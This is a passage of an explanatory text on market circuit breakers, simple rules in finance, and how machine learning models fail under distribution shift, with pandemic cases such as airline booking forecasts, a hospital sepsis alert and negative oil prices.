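US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash. In May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the Flash Crash did not quite reach. Regulators approved tighter thresholds and a new system of price bands in 2012, and exchanges began using both in 2013.

| Control | What sets it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | Stock trading stops for 15 minutes |
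| Market-wide halt, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Trading stops for the day |
| Single-stock price band | A large company's share reaches 5% above or below its average over the last five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or the firm's total exposure | The broker's system rejects it |
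| Kill switch | A person or a preset limit activates it | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones |

The bands are wider for smaller companies and low-priced shares. Regulators also banned stub quotes. The pre-trade rule was already in force when Knight failed, but in its reviews Knight had listed its existing controls without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Each control addresses a different kind of failure. A market-wide halt would not have helped the funds in August 2007, because the S&P 500 rose on the first two days in the table above. It would not have stopped Knight either, since the firm was buying some stocks and selling others. Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture, but they do not limit how much a firm can buy at prices within the bands.

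The market-wide halt thresholds in force since 2013 were first reached in March 2020, when a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered the level 1 halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so a halt did not necessarily end the fall. But the index never fell 13%, the level 2 threshold, and the exchanges reopened without serious trouble. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and helped to calm the market. However, the group's members had designed or used the system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it.

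### Whether halts hasten selling

A trading halt can give people a reason to sell before it begins. Someone who might need cash, or who has borrowed to buy shares, does not want to be unable to sell while the market is shut. If enough people sell for this reason, prices fall faster as they approach the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can lower prices, raise volatility near the threshold and make the halt more likely.

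On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour. Both times, prices reached the second threshold within minutes of the reopening. Regulators suspended the system after four trading days. In New York on 27 October 1997, the Dow similarly reached a second limit about 25 minutes after a first halt, and the market closed early. SEC staff later reported that some traders had hurried to sell before the second halt.

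In both cases the thresholds were close together, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. The current US thresholds are six percentage points apart, and reaching the second leads to another 15-minute pause, which probably weakens the incentive to rush to trade before a halt. The working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight selling of futures, so there was little time to observe one.

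Halts in single stocks cause a different problem by making funds that hold those stocks harder to price. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares, and traders keep its price close to the value of those shares by comparing the two. With so many prices missing or out of date, they could not do this reliably, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

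The evidence supports short trading halts with widely spaced thresholds, which give people time to check prices and find cash, but it does not show that every halt is better than none.

### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros, two Bank of England officials, argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that regulators should respond to the financial crisis with simpler rules. Dogs catch frisbees without solving equations of motion, apparently by running so that the frisbee stays at a steady angle in their view. Haldane and Madouros thought bank rules had instead become more complex. International rules let large banks use models with thousands or even millions of parameters to decide how risky their assets were, and therefore how much capital they needed.

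"The Dog and the Frisbee" (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) compared two measures of capital for about 100 large banks at the end of 2006. The first divides capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets considered safer count for less. The second, the leverage ratio, is roughly capital divided by all assets. The leverage ratio distinguished banks that later failed from those that survived, but the risk-weighted ratio did not do so reliably. This evidence is limited because the banks all went through the same crisis, so their outcomes were not independent. Assets with low risk weights, including highly rated mortgage securities, also did unusually badly in that crisis.

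Critics replied that a simple ratio encourages banks to buy riskier assets, since a government bond and a speculative loan need the same capital. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that European banks with low leverage ratios took slightly more risk once regulators began to introduce the rule, but their extra capital more than offset the added risk. Regulators kept both the risk-weighted requirement and the leverage ratio, which serves as a minimum in case the risk weights are wrong.

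*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 ways of choosing a portfolio with dividing the money equally among the available assets. Across seven datasets, none of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on new data.

The reason is estimation error. A standard optimiser for 25 assets needs estimates of 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances. The averages are the hardest to estimate. If an asset's monthly volatility is 5%, ten years of data give its average return with a standard error of 5%/√120, or 0.46% a month. That is about 5.5% a year, as large as many of the differences in return an investor hopes to find. The optimiser then puts the most money into assets whose past returns were partly luck. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the optimiser would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat an equal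 split among 25 assets.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that the test had made optimisation look bad by estimating returns from short windows of recent data. It also argued that longer histories, or even rough assumptions, gave better results than equal shares. *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) found that a mixture of equal shares and an optimised portfolio often did better than either. These replies weaken the case for equal shares as a universal rule, but they support its main lesson, because both methods work by relying less on noisy recent averages.

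None of this shows that simple rules work better in events outside the data. The 250-year figure assumes that markets behave the same way throughout, so equal shares win there because data are scarce, not because markets changed. An investor who had put equal shares into 25 mortgage securities in 2006 would still have lost heavily. The algorithm that sold 9% of volume was also very simple. In the mortgage example, the model with independent defaults badly underestimates the risk, although it is the simpler one, needing one number where the model with a shared bad year needs three.

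Order limits are simple in a more useful way because they do not depend on an estimate of how markets will behave. If someone had connected Knight's $2 million limit to the router, it could have prevented most of the loss even if it had been fifty times higher.

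## Learned models and shifted data, 2000 to 2026

An order limit reduces the damage from a bad prediction but does not improve the prediction. Since about 2000, machine learning researchers have studied when a model fitted to old data will predict well on new data. They have proved some theorems, but much of what they know comes from testing image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures.

### What average error leaves out

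Before fitting a model, developers usually set aside a random part of the historical data, called the test set, and later measure the model's error on it. The test set comes from the same source as the rest of the data, so it has the same gaps. If p_old(x) is how often the input x occurred in the past, and L(x) is the model's average error on that input, the test estimates

average error = Σ p_old(x) × L(x)

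An input that never occurred has a p_old(x) of zero and adds nothing to the sum, however badly the model would handle it. Rare inputs add very little. Suppose 0.1% of a car camera's old pictures were taken at night and the model gets all of them wrong. Those mistakes add only 0.1 percentage points to its average error. If the car is then used in the evenings and half of its new pictures are taken at night, the same model is wrong at least half the time.

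A model with a low average error can also make predictions that depend on very little information. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, looked for confident predictions that change when some input fields go missing or become noisy, using seven datasets that included loan and census records. A reviewer who could check only 20% of cases would catch 32% to 37% of these fragile predictions by choosing cases using the model's confidence or a similar score, compared with 20% by choosing at random. The paper's method, which removes groups of fields in turn and records how soon the answer changes, caught 89%. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the definition of a fragile prediction also involved removing or distorting fields.

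### Weighting old examples to match new conditions

An analyst who knows how the mix of inputs will change can allow for it by counting some old examples more than others. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, derived weights for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. The importance weight of an example with input x is

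w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose 90% of a camera system's old pictures were taken in the daytime, when its error rate is 2%, and 10% at night, when its error rate is 20%. Its average error rate is 3.8%. If half of the new pictures will be taken at night, each old daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each old night picture gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average error rate is 11%, which is correct for the new mix. Developers can also use these weights when fitting the model, so that mistakes at night count for more.

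The method fails if there are no old night pictures. Their weight would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there would be no pictures to apply it to. Software that processes only the old examples would give each daytime picture a weight of 0.5 and report an error of 1%. That is lower than the unweighted figure of 2%, even though half of the new pictures are night pictures and the old data has none.

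In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) weight each old example by the ratio of its input's probability in the new data to its probability in the old data, and assume that this ratio is finite. They call their problem "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where there are few old examples but not none. Even then, the weights can make results unstable. If 10 of 1,000 old pictures were taken at night and half of the new ones will be, each night picture gets a weight of 50. By a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted pictures carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones.

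A common compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the results more stable but corrects less of the shift. Sugiyama and colleagues choose the power by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, and they apply the importance weights to those checks too. In 1,000 simulated datasets, their method had an average error of 0.077 on new data, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best choice in hindsight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on facts the analyst usually doesn't know, such as the severity of the shift, and proposes averaging models instead of relying on one choice of power.

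Weighting often has little effect on large neural networks. Shimodaira had shown that, given enough data, equal weights are best unless the model cannot represent the true relationship. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights clearly changed standard networks early in training, but that after enough training, most weight ratios up to 256 to 1 made no visible difference. This is probably because a flexible network eventually fits almost every training example, and a fitted example adds little to the total error at any weight. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same fading effect.

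### An upper limit on error in new conditions

Importance weights rely on the correct outputs staying the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and derived an upper limit on a model's error on new data. For a yes-or-no classifier h, chosen from a set of possible models H, the limit is

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

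The error on new data is at most the error on old data, plus half the distance d between the old and new inputs, plus a term for how much the old and new conditions require different models. The full theorem adds an allowance for error in estimating d from a sample, and this allowance shrinks as the sample grows.

The distance d, written d_HΔH in the paper, ranges from 0 to 2. Analysts can estimate it without knowing any correct answers for the new data by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Strictly, this classifier must be one that marks the inputs on which a particular pair of models in H disagree. If the best such classifier is wrong about 40% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones, d is 2 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.4), or 0.4. With an old error of 5% and a λ of 3%, the new error is at most 5% + 20% + 3%, or 28%, where the 20% is half of d. If the classifier can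 separate old and new inputs perfectly, half of d is already 100%, so the limit excludes no error rate.

The last term, λ (unrelated to the decay factor in RiskMetrics), is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single model in H can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves from one group of users to another. Users mostly agree about what is spam, so one filter can work for everybody and λ is small. In the Los Angeles fires, a model whose only input was a street's emptiness would have had to rate the same street as good on most days and bad during an evacuation to do well in both conditions. When λ is large, no model in H does well on both the old and new data, so there is no reason to expect training on the old data to produce one that works on the new. Calculating λ requires correct answers from the new conditions, which the analyst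 often lacks.

The formula gives a worst case, and a model may do much better. It is most useful for identifying what must be true before low error on old data is any assurance.

A related version replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new labelling rules, which link inputs to correct outputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this average has no definite value when some new inputs lie where there were no old ones. If a dataset has no night pictures, any rule for labelling them is consistent with it, so there is no single old rule to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the same argument and notes that researchers often assume that such cases don't occur. In causal inference, this assumption is called positivity.

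Chen and Xia propose pairing new inputs with nearby old ones and comparing the labels within each pair. Analysts can estimate the resulting number from labelled samples of both old and new data. Their limit on the error also assumes that the model's output changes only gradually as the input changes, and the limit becomes looser as the pairs get further apart.

### What models do beyond their data

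When a model has no training examples similar to a new case, its prediction depends largely on the type of model. Suppose a power company fits models of electricity demand to data in which the temperature never exceeded 35°C.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and gives one answer at the end of each path. If its last test on hot days is whether the temperature is above 33°C, it might predict 900 megawatts of electricity demand, the average for such days in the data, at both 38°C and 48°C. A random forest, which combines many trees, gives a smoother curve that also goes flat beyond the data. A straight-line model that adds 20 megawatts for each degree keeps adding them however hot it gets. The tree would do better if demand levelled off once every air conditioner was running, and the line would do better if demand kept rising, but data that stop at 35°C don't show which will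 happen.

Many neural networks behave like the line far from their data. They use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Some regions extend forever, so a straight path away from the data eventually enters one of them and stays there.

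This can make a classifier more confident as its inputs become less like the training data. With two classes, a network typically turns its score s into a probability using 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the score rises by 0.8 for each unit of distance from the boundary between the classes, it is 1.6 at distance 2, which gives a confidence of 83%. At distance 10 the score is 8 and the confidence is 99.97%, whether or not the training data included any examples that far from the boundary.

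The table compares three classifiers that all give 83% at distance 2, where their data end.

| Type of classifier | Confidence at distance 2 | Confidence at distance 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 83% | 99.97% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 83% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | 83% | about 50% |

An RBF network scores an input by how close it is to the training examples. When the input is far from all of them, the score approaches zero and the confidence approaches an even split between the classes.

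Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence in one of its classes as close to 100% as desired. When they tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to reach 99.9% confidence.

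The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because a pixel's brightness has a maximum. The same network was still overconfident on valid images that belonged to none of its categories. Its average confidence was 95% on its own test photographs, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give low confidence on noise, which reduced their average confidence on it to 10%, the lowest possible with ten categories, without increasing the error on ordinary photographs. But average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories, so training on noise did not help with unfamiliar inputs that looked more like the original data. Confidence alone is therefore a weak basis for deciding when a system should switch to a fallback.

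### Shortcuts and underspecified models

A model can also fail on familiar-looking inputs if it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn them around lesions they thought were cancerous, so pictures with ink more often showed cancer. But the classifier is meant to help with diagnosis before anyone has marked the skin.

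In this case, a model that ignored the ink would do worse on the old pictures, because the ink carries information about the doctor's judgement. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in another problem, which they call underspecification. The data and the fitting method may allow many models with equally low error on the test set, and those models may behave differently in new conditions. The developer gets one of them more or less by chance.

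Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, and forecasters can estimate only this difference from the case count. The growth rate is 0.1 if β is 0.2 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.6 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early cases equally well, but about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first, and about 1.5% in the second. Fitting the early cases more closely cannot show which version is right, so forecasters need other information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

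D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and other chance elements of training. The researchers also produced 30 copies of a larger network, BiT. All 30 started from the same version, already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and differed only in the chance elements of their final training on ImageNet.

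They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as blur to ImageNet's test pictures, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the most severe level of damage.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
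|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

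Chance accounts for only a small part of this failure, since every copy did badly. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. That standard deviation understates, by an unknown amount, how much models that fit the data equally well can differ, because changing the seed produces only some of them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between the copies on these images than on the ordinary test set. Two of the copies had nearly the same calibration (how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease) on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

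Researchers built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, using data from a mostly British group. People tend to inherit certain genetic variants together, so a score can use one in place of another with little effect on its accuracy. The scores did about equally well on other British people, but their ranking there was only weakly correlated (0.135) with their ranking in a non-British group. A variant that is usually inherited with the one that affects eye pressure in one population may not be inherited with it in another.

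A developer who retrains a model each month therefore cannot assume that last month's test results for unusual conditions still apply, even if the data and the model's accuracy in ordinary conditions have hardly changed.

### What the tests of shifted data found

Researchers have built many tests to measure how much performance models lose under distribution shift. One of the most influential was meant to keep the shift as small as possible. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures to collect a second ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2. They took pictures from the same website and period, and gave workers the same labelling instructions.

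Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error was only about one point either way, too small to explain these drops. A similar test with CIFAR-10 produced drops of 3 to 15 points.

One suspicion was that developers had tuned their models to the old test pictures over many years. If so, newer models should have lost more of their advantage on the new set. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the results for ImageNet lay close to a straight line:

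new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that small choices in selecting pictures greatly affected accuracy.

Later research attributes part of the drop to how the test was built and scored. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, cite an analysis in which correcting for a statistical bias in how the pictures were selected left only 3.6 points unexplained. They also attribute part of the drop to the usual scoring, which accepts only one label even though many pictures show several objects. A model that names the dog in a picture labelled "sofa" gets no credit. An earlier hand count put the share of multi-object pictures at 30.0%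 in the original test and 34.4% in ImageNetV2. When Anzaku and colleagues scored 315 models in a way that allowed for several valid labels, the gap between the two tests became much smaller.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the original test pictures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. These errors matter most for the pictures that look hardest. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the same pictures and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear result from the relabelling, 61% were mislabelled, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. In ImageNetV2, 67% of the pictures that every classifier got wrong were mislabelled.

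A test built from pictures that models get wrong may contain labelling mistakes as well as difficult cases. But ImageNet-C distorts the pictures from the ordinary ImageNet test and keeps their labels, so wrong labels cannot explain why ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76% to 20% when the pictures were pixelated.

ImageNet-C tests models on damage such as blur and compression, which is common in the huge collections of web pictures used to train newer models. A newer model may therefore score well because it is better at handling unfamiliar damage or because it trained on similar pictures. In 2025 Fanfei Li and colleagues introduced a replacement, LAION-C, with six kinds of distortion designed to be rare on the web. The leading models of the time found it difficult, but the best of them matched or beat the best human observers.

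WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in the winter of 2020 to 2021, uses shifts that occur in practice. In one dataset, models trained to recognise tumour tissue in slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from another, and average accuracy fell from 93% to 70%. In another, models identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and a score that gives each species equal weight fell from 47 to 31 at new camera locations. Training methods intended for such shifts did not close the gaps.

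*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models across several of these tests. Models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions usually had higher accuracy in new ones, as on ImageNetV2. The relationship was strong for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite pictures and the animal photographs, but weaker for the tumour slides and some kinds of artificial image damage.

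This result probably differs from D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy predicted little because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues included models whose ordinary accuracy differed by many points. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 differed by a fraction of a point, so chance determined most of the remaining variation. Ordinary accuracy can help a buyer choose between a weak model and a strong one, but not between two strong ones with almost the same score. Accuracy can also drop sharply even when the results fall on a straight line, since the line shows how models rank, not whether any of them is good enough.

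Averages over a whole test may also hide exceptions. In a 2025 paper, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues searched widely used tests for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found some, which sometimes made up more than half of a test. Because the search was designed to find such groups, the results do not show how often a user would encounter them, but they do show that such groups can exist even when the overall correlation is strong.

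### Broader data or causal structure

Some researchers think the best protection against shift is to train on a wider variety of data. The BiT results support this view. BiT, which was initially trained on about 300 million pictures, beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on ordinary ImageNet, by 26 on ObjectNet and by 36 on pixelated pictures. BiT is also a larger network, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the data.

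In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues investigated why CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on web pictures and their captions, lost much less accuracy than earlier models on several shifted versions of ImageNet. They tested five possible reasons, including the size of the training set and the use of captions, and found that the diversity of the pictures mattered most. Broader data probably help by covering conditions that were previously outside the training data, which is also the concern about ImageNet-C.

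Training the skin cancer program on more pictures from the same clinics would not have fixed it, because those pictures would have contained ink too. This is the argument for building in causal structure, meaning the relationships that produce the outcome and should persist when circumstances change. Cancer changes how skin looks in any clinic, but whether a picture contains ink depends on local habit.

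A program cannot tell from one body of data which relationships will hold elsewhere, so several methods compare data from different places, called environments, and favour relationships that stay the same in all of them. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues tested one such method, invariant risk minimization, by having programs sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into two groups. A digit's shape indicated the correct group 75% of the time in every environment. Its colour did so 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in another, but only 10% in the final test. Ordinary training relied on colour and got 17% of the test right, while the new method got 67%.

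The method depended on colour being more reliable in one training environment than in the other. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both, the data would not have shown that it was the less stable clue. Similarly, comparing ten hospitals would not show that ink is an unstable clue if doctors at all ten mark suspicious lesions in the same way.

Results on more realistic data were disappointing. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare such methods fairly on seven collections of images. In one collection, a model might train on photographs, cartoons and paintings, then be tested on sketches. When they gave every method the same tuning effort, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier improvements had apparently come from more careful tuning.

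A 2024 study by Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt is more direct evidence against relying on causes alone. For 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health and employment, they identified the inputs that plausibly cause the outcome. On all 16 tasks, models that used every available input were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both familiar and new settings. An input that does not cause an outcome can still be a reliable sign of it, as a fever is of an infection. Leaving out such an input usually lowers accuracy, and helps only if its link with the outcome no longer holds.

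Defenders of causal methods reply that the tests rarely include such a break. In another 2025 paper, Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a test can measure reliance on shortcuts only if the shortcut becomes misleading enough to hurt the models that use it. On such a test, models with higher ordinary accuracy should not reliably do better on the shifted data, but on most popular tests they do. If this argument is right, DomainBed's results are weak evidence about cases like the ink.

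The evidence therefore favours broader data when the inputs change but their meaning does not, as with blurred pictures or unfamiliar camera angles. It favours causal methods when a strong clue reverses and the training data come from environments where the clue's reliability varies. The clearest success of causal methods used artificially coloured digits. Neither approach helps much when the old data contain no trace of the change, unless somebody supplies knowledge from elsewhere. For the skin cancer program, a dermatologist could simply point out the ink, so that developers can crop it out or collect pictures taken before the skin is marked.

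## The pandemic as a test of systems in use, 2020 and 2021

In early 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic changed travel, illness and market prices within a few weeks. Decision systems in many industries faced unfamiliar conditions at about the same time, which makes it possible to compare how they failed and what their operators did. The comparison is biased because most published accounts concern systems that failed badly enough to attract attention, and nobody seems to have counted the systems that still worked adequately.

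### Airline booking forecasts

An airline's revenue management system forecasts how many people will want to book each flight at each fare. It then limits how many seats the airline sells cheaply, so that some seats remain for passengers who book late and pay more. Amadeus, which sells such systems, based its forecasts on a year of records from completed flights and used current bookings to adjust the forecasts for particular departure dates. This method assumes that next year's passengers will book much as last year's did.

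Vinod's *Airline revenue planning and the COVID-19 pandemic* cites figures showing that airlines carried 4.5 billion passengers in 2019 and 1.8 billion in 2020. US airlines carried about 96% fewer passengers in April 2020 than a year earlier. In September 2001, after the attacks, US passenger numbers fell by about a third, and the world total for that year fell by only about 2%. An airline that had kept its 2001 records would have had an example of a sudden drop, but a much smaller one.

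Airlines could no longer plan far ahead. In December 2019, eight US airlines scheduled on average 98% of the capacity they had planned that September. In December 2020, the average was 56%, and the airlines made most of the cuts only a month or two before departure.

Cancelled flights also left gaps in the booking records. Suppose a Friday flight usually gets 120 bookings, and the airline cancels it for 13 weeks of the year. Software that counts each cancelled flight as zero bookings will calculate an average of 90, although the flights that flew averaged 120. The same error occurs when risk software treats a closed market as a day with no price change.

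This error can reinforce itself. If the airline's forecast of demand for expensive tickets is too low, it sells more seats at low fares, passengers who book late buy those seats, and the new records seem to confirm that few people will pay the higher fare. Researchers described this before the pandemic and called it the spiral-down effect. During the pandemic, though, many people had stopped wanting to fly, and booking counts can't distinguish them from people who wanted to travel but had no flight to book.

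Amadeus stopped adding the abnormal months to its records of completed flights, so the basic forecast still relied on pre-pandemic data, and airlines' analysts adjusted the results by hand. It also developed a method that separates the parts of the forecast likely to persist through the pandemic, such as the differences between seasons and days of the week, from those likely to change, such as total demand. The method re-estimates only the second group from recent bookings. If the old model predicts 120 bookings on Fridays and 80 on Tuesdays, and the airline is getting 36 and 24, the method can multiply both forecasts by 0.3 and keep the weekly pattern. Estimating one multiplier takes only a few weeks of data, whereas estimating a seasonal pattern takes at least a year.

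The weekly pattern may have been less durable, because business travellers tend to fly on different days from holidaymakers and, as Vinod notes, corporate travel had almost disappeared. Amadeus gives no figures for the new method's accuracy.

Vinod would rely less on forecasts and more on current warning signs. One is the share of customers that an airline turns away at each fare. An airline should turn away a larger share of customers seeking low fares than of those willing to pay full price. If the opposite happens, its seat limits are wrong, whatever the forecast was. Vinod acknowledges that airlines had not yet tried the full approach.

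### A sepsis alert at 24 hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many US hospitals use a model from Epic Systems, a medical records company, to score each patient's risk and alert staff when the score is high. Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital complained that there were too many alerts, and in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned them off.

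Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the false alarms to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. If another 100 patients arrive with fevers caused by COVID-19, and only 5 have bacterial sepsis, the share among all 200 falls to 12.5%. A model fitted to the earlier patients would still treat fever as a sign of a 20% risk.

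Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted at most one alert per patient per day at Michigan and three other health systems. The table shows daily figures for all 24 hospitals combined.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
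| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from healthier patients staying away, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the figure to only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or had a different illness.

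Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were correct, so their figures don't show that the model had become less accurate. COVID-19 patients were often gravely ill, and some of the extra alerts may have been justified. Even correct alerts can burden staff who are short of time, and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial infections.

Turning the model off probably did little harm. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. It was therefore weak even before the pandemic, and doctors and nurses could look for sepsis without it. Nurses noticed the problem first, but a daily count of alerts would also have revealed it, even before anyone knew which patients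 had sepsis.

### The negative oil price of 20 April 2020

Oil traders faced negative prices, which their models could not represent. The main US crude oil futures contract requires anyone who still holds it at expiry to take delivery of 1,000 barrels at Cushing, Oklahoma. Most traders don't want the oil, so they sell before then. By April 2020, demand for fuel had collapsed and the storage tanks at Cushing were nearly full.

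The contract for May delivery closed at $18.27 a barrel on Friday 17 April. On Monday, its second-to-last day of trading, it fell below zero at 2:08 p.m. and settled at −$37.63, according to the CFTC's *Interim Staff Report* (2020). The price had never been negative since trading began in 1983. Prices for later months stayed positive, and the May contract settled at $10.01 the next day.

A negative price means the seller pays the buyer. This can make sense for someone who has to accept oil and has nowhere to put it, and *Negative Oil & Nickel Squeeze* (2026) describes a barrel that nobody could deliver as having had a negative value. The CFTC's staff listed possible influences, including the lack of storage and an unusually large number of open contracts, but did not settle on a cause. One of the agency's commissioners called their report "incomplete and inadequate" (Berkovitz (2020), in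 *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report*). This contract had never had a negative price before, but other energy markets had, including Texas natural gas and European electricity in 2019.

The usual model for options on oil futures, known as Black's model or Black–Scholes, assumes that prices move by percentages. Choi, Kwak and colleagues (2021), in *A Black–Scholes user's guide to the Bachelier model*, compare it with a model that the French mathematician Louis Bachelier published in 1900, in which prices move by amounts of money:

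Black: dF = σF dW

Bachelier: dF = σ_N dW

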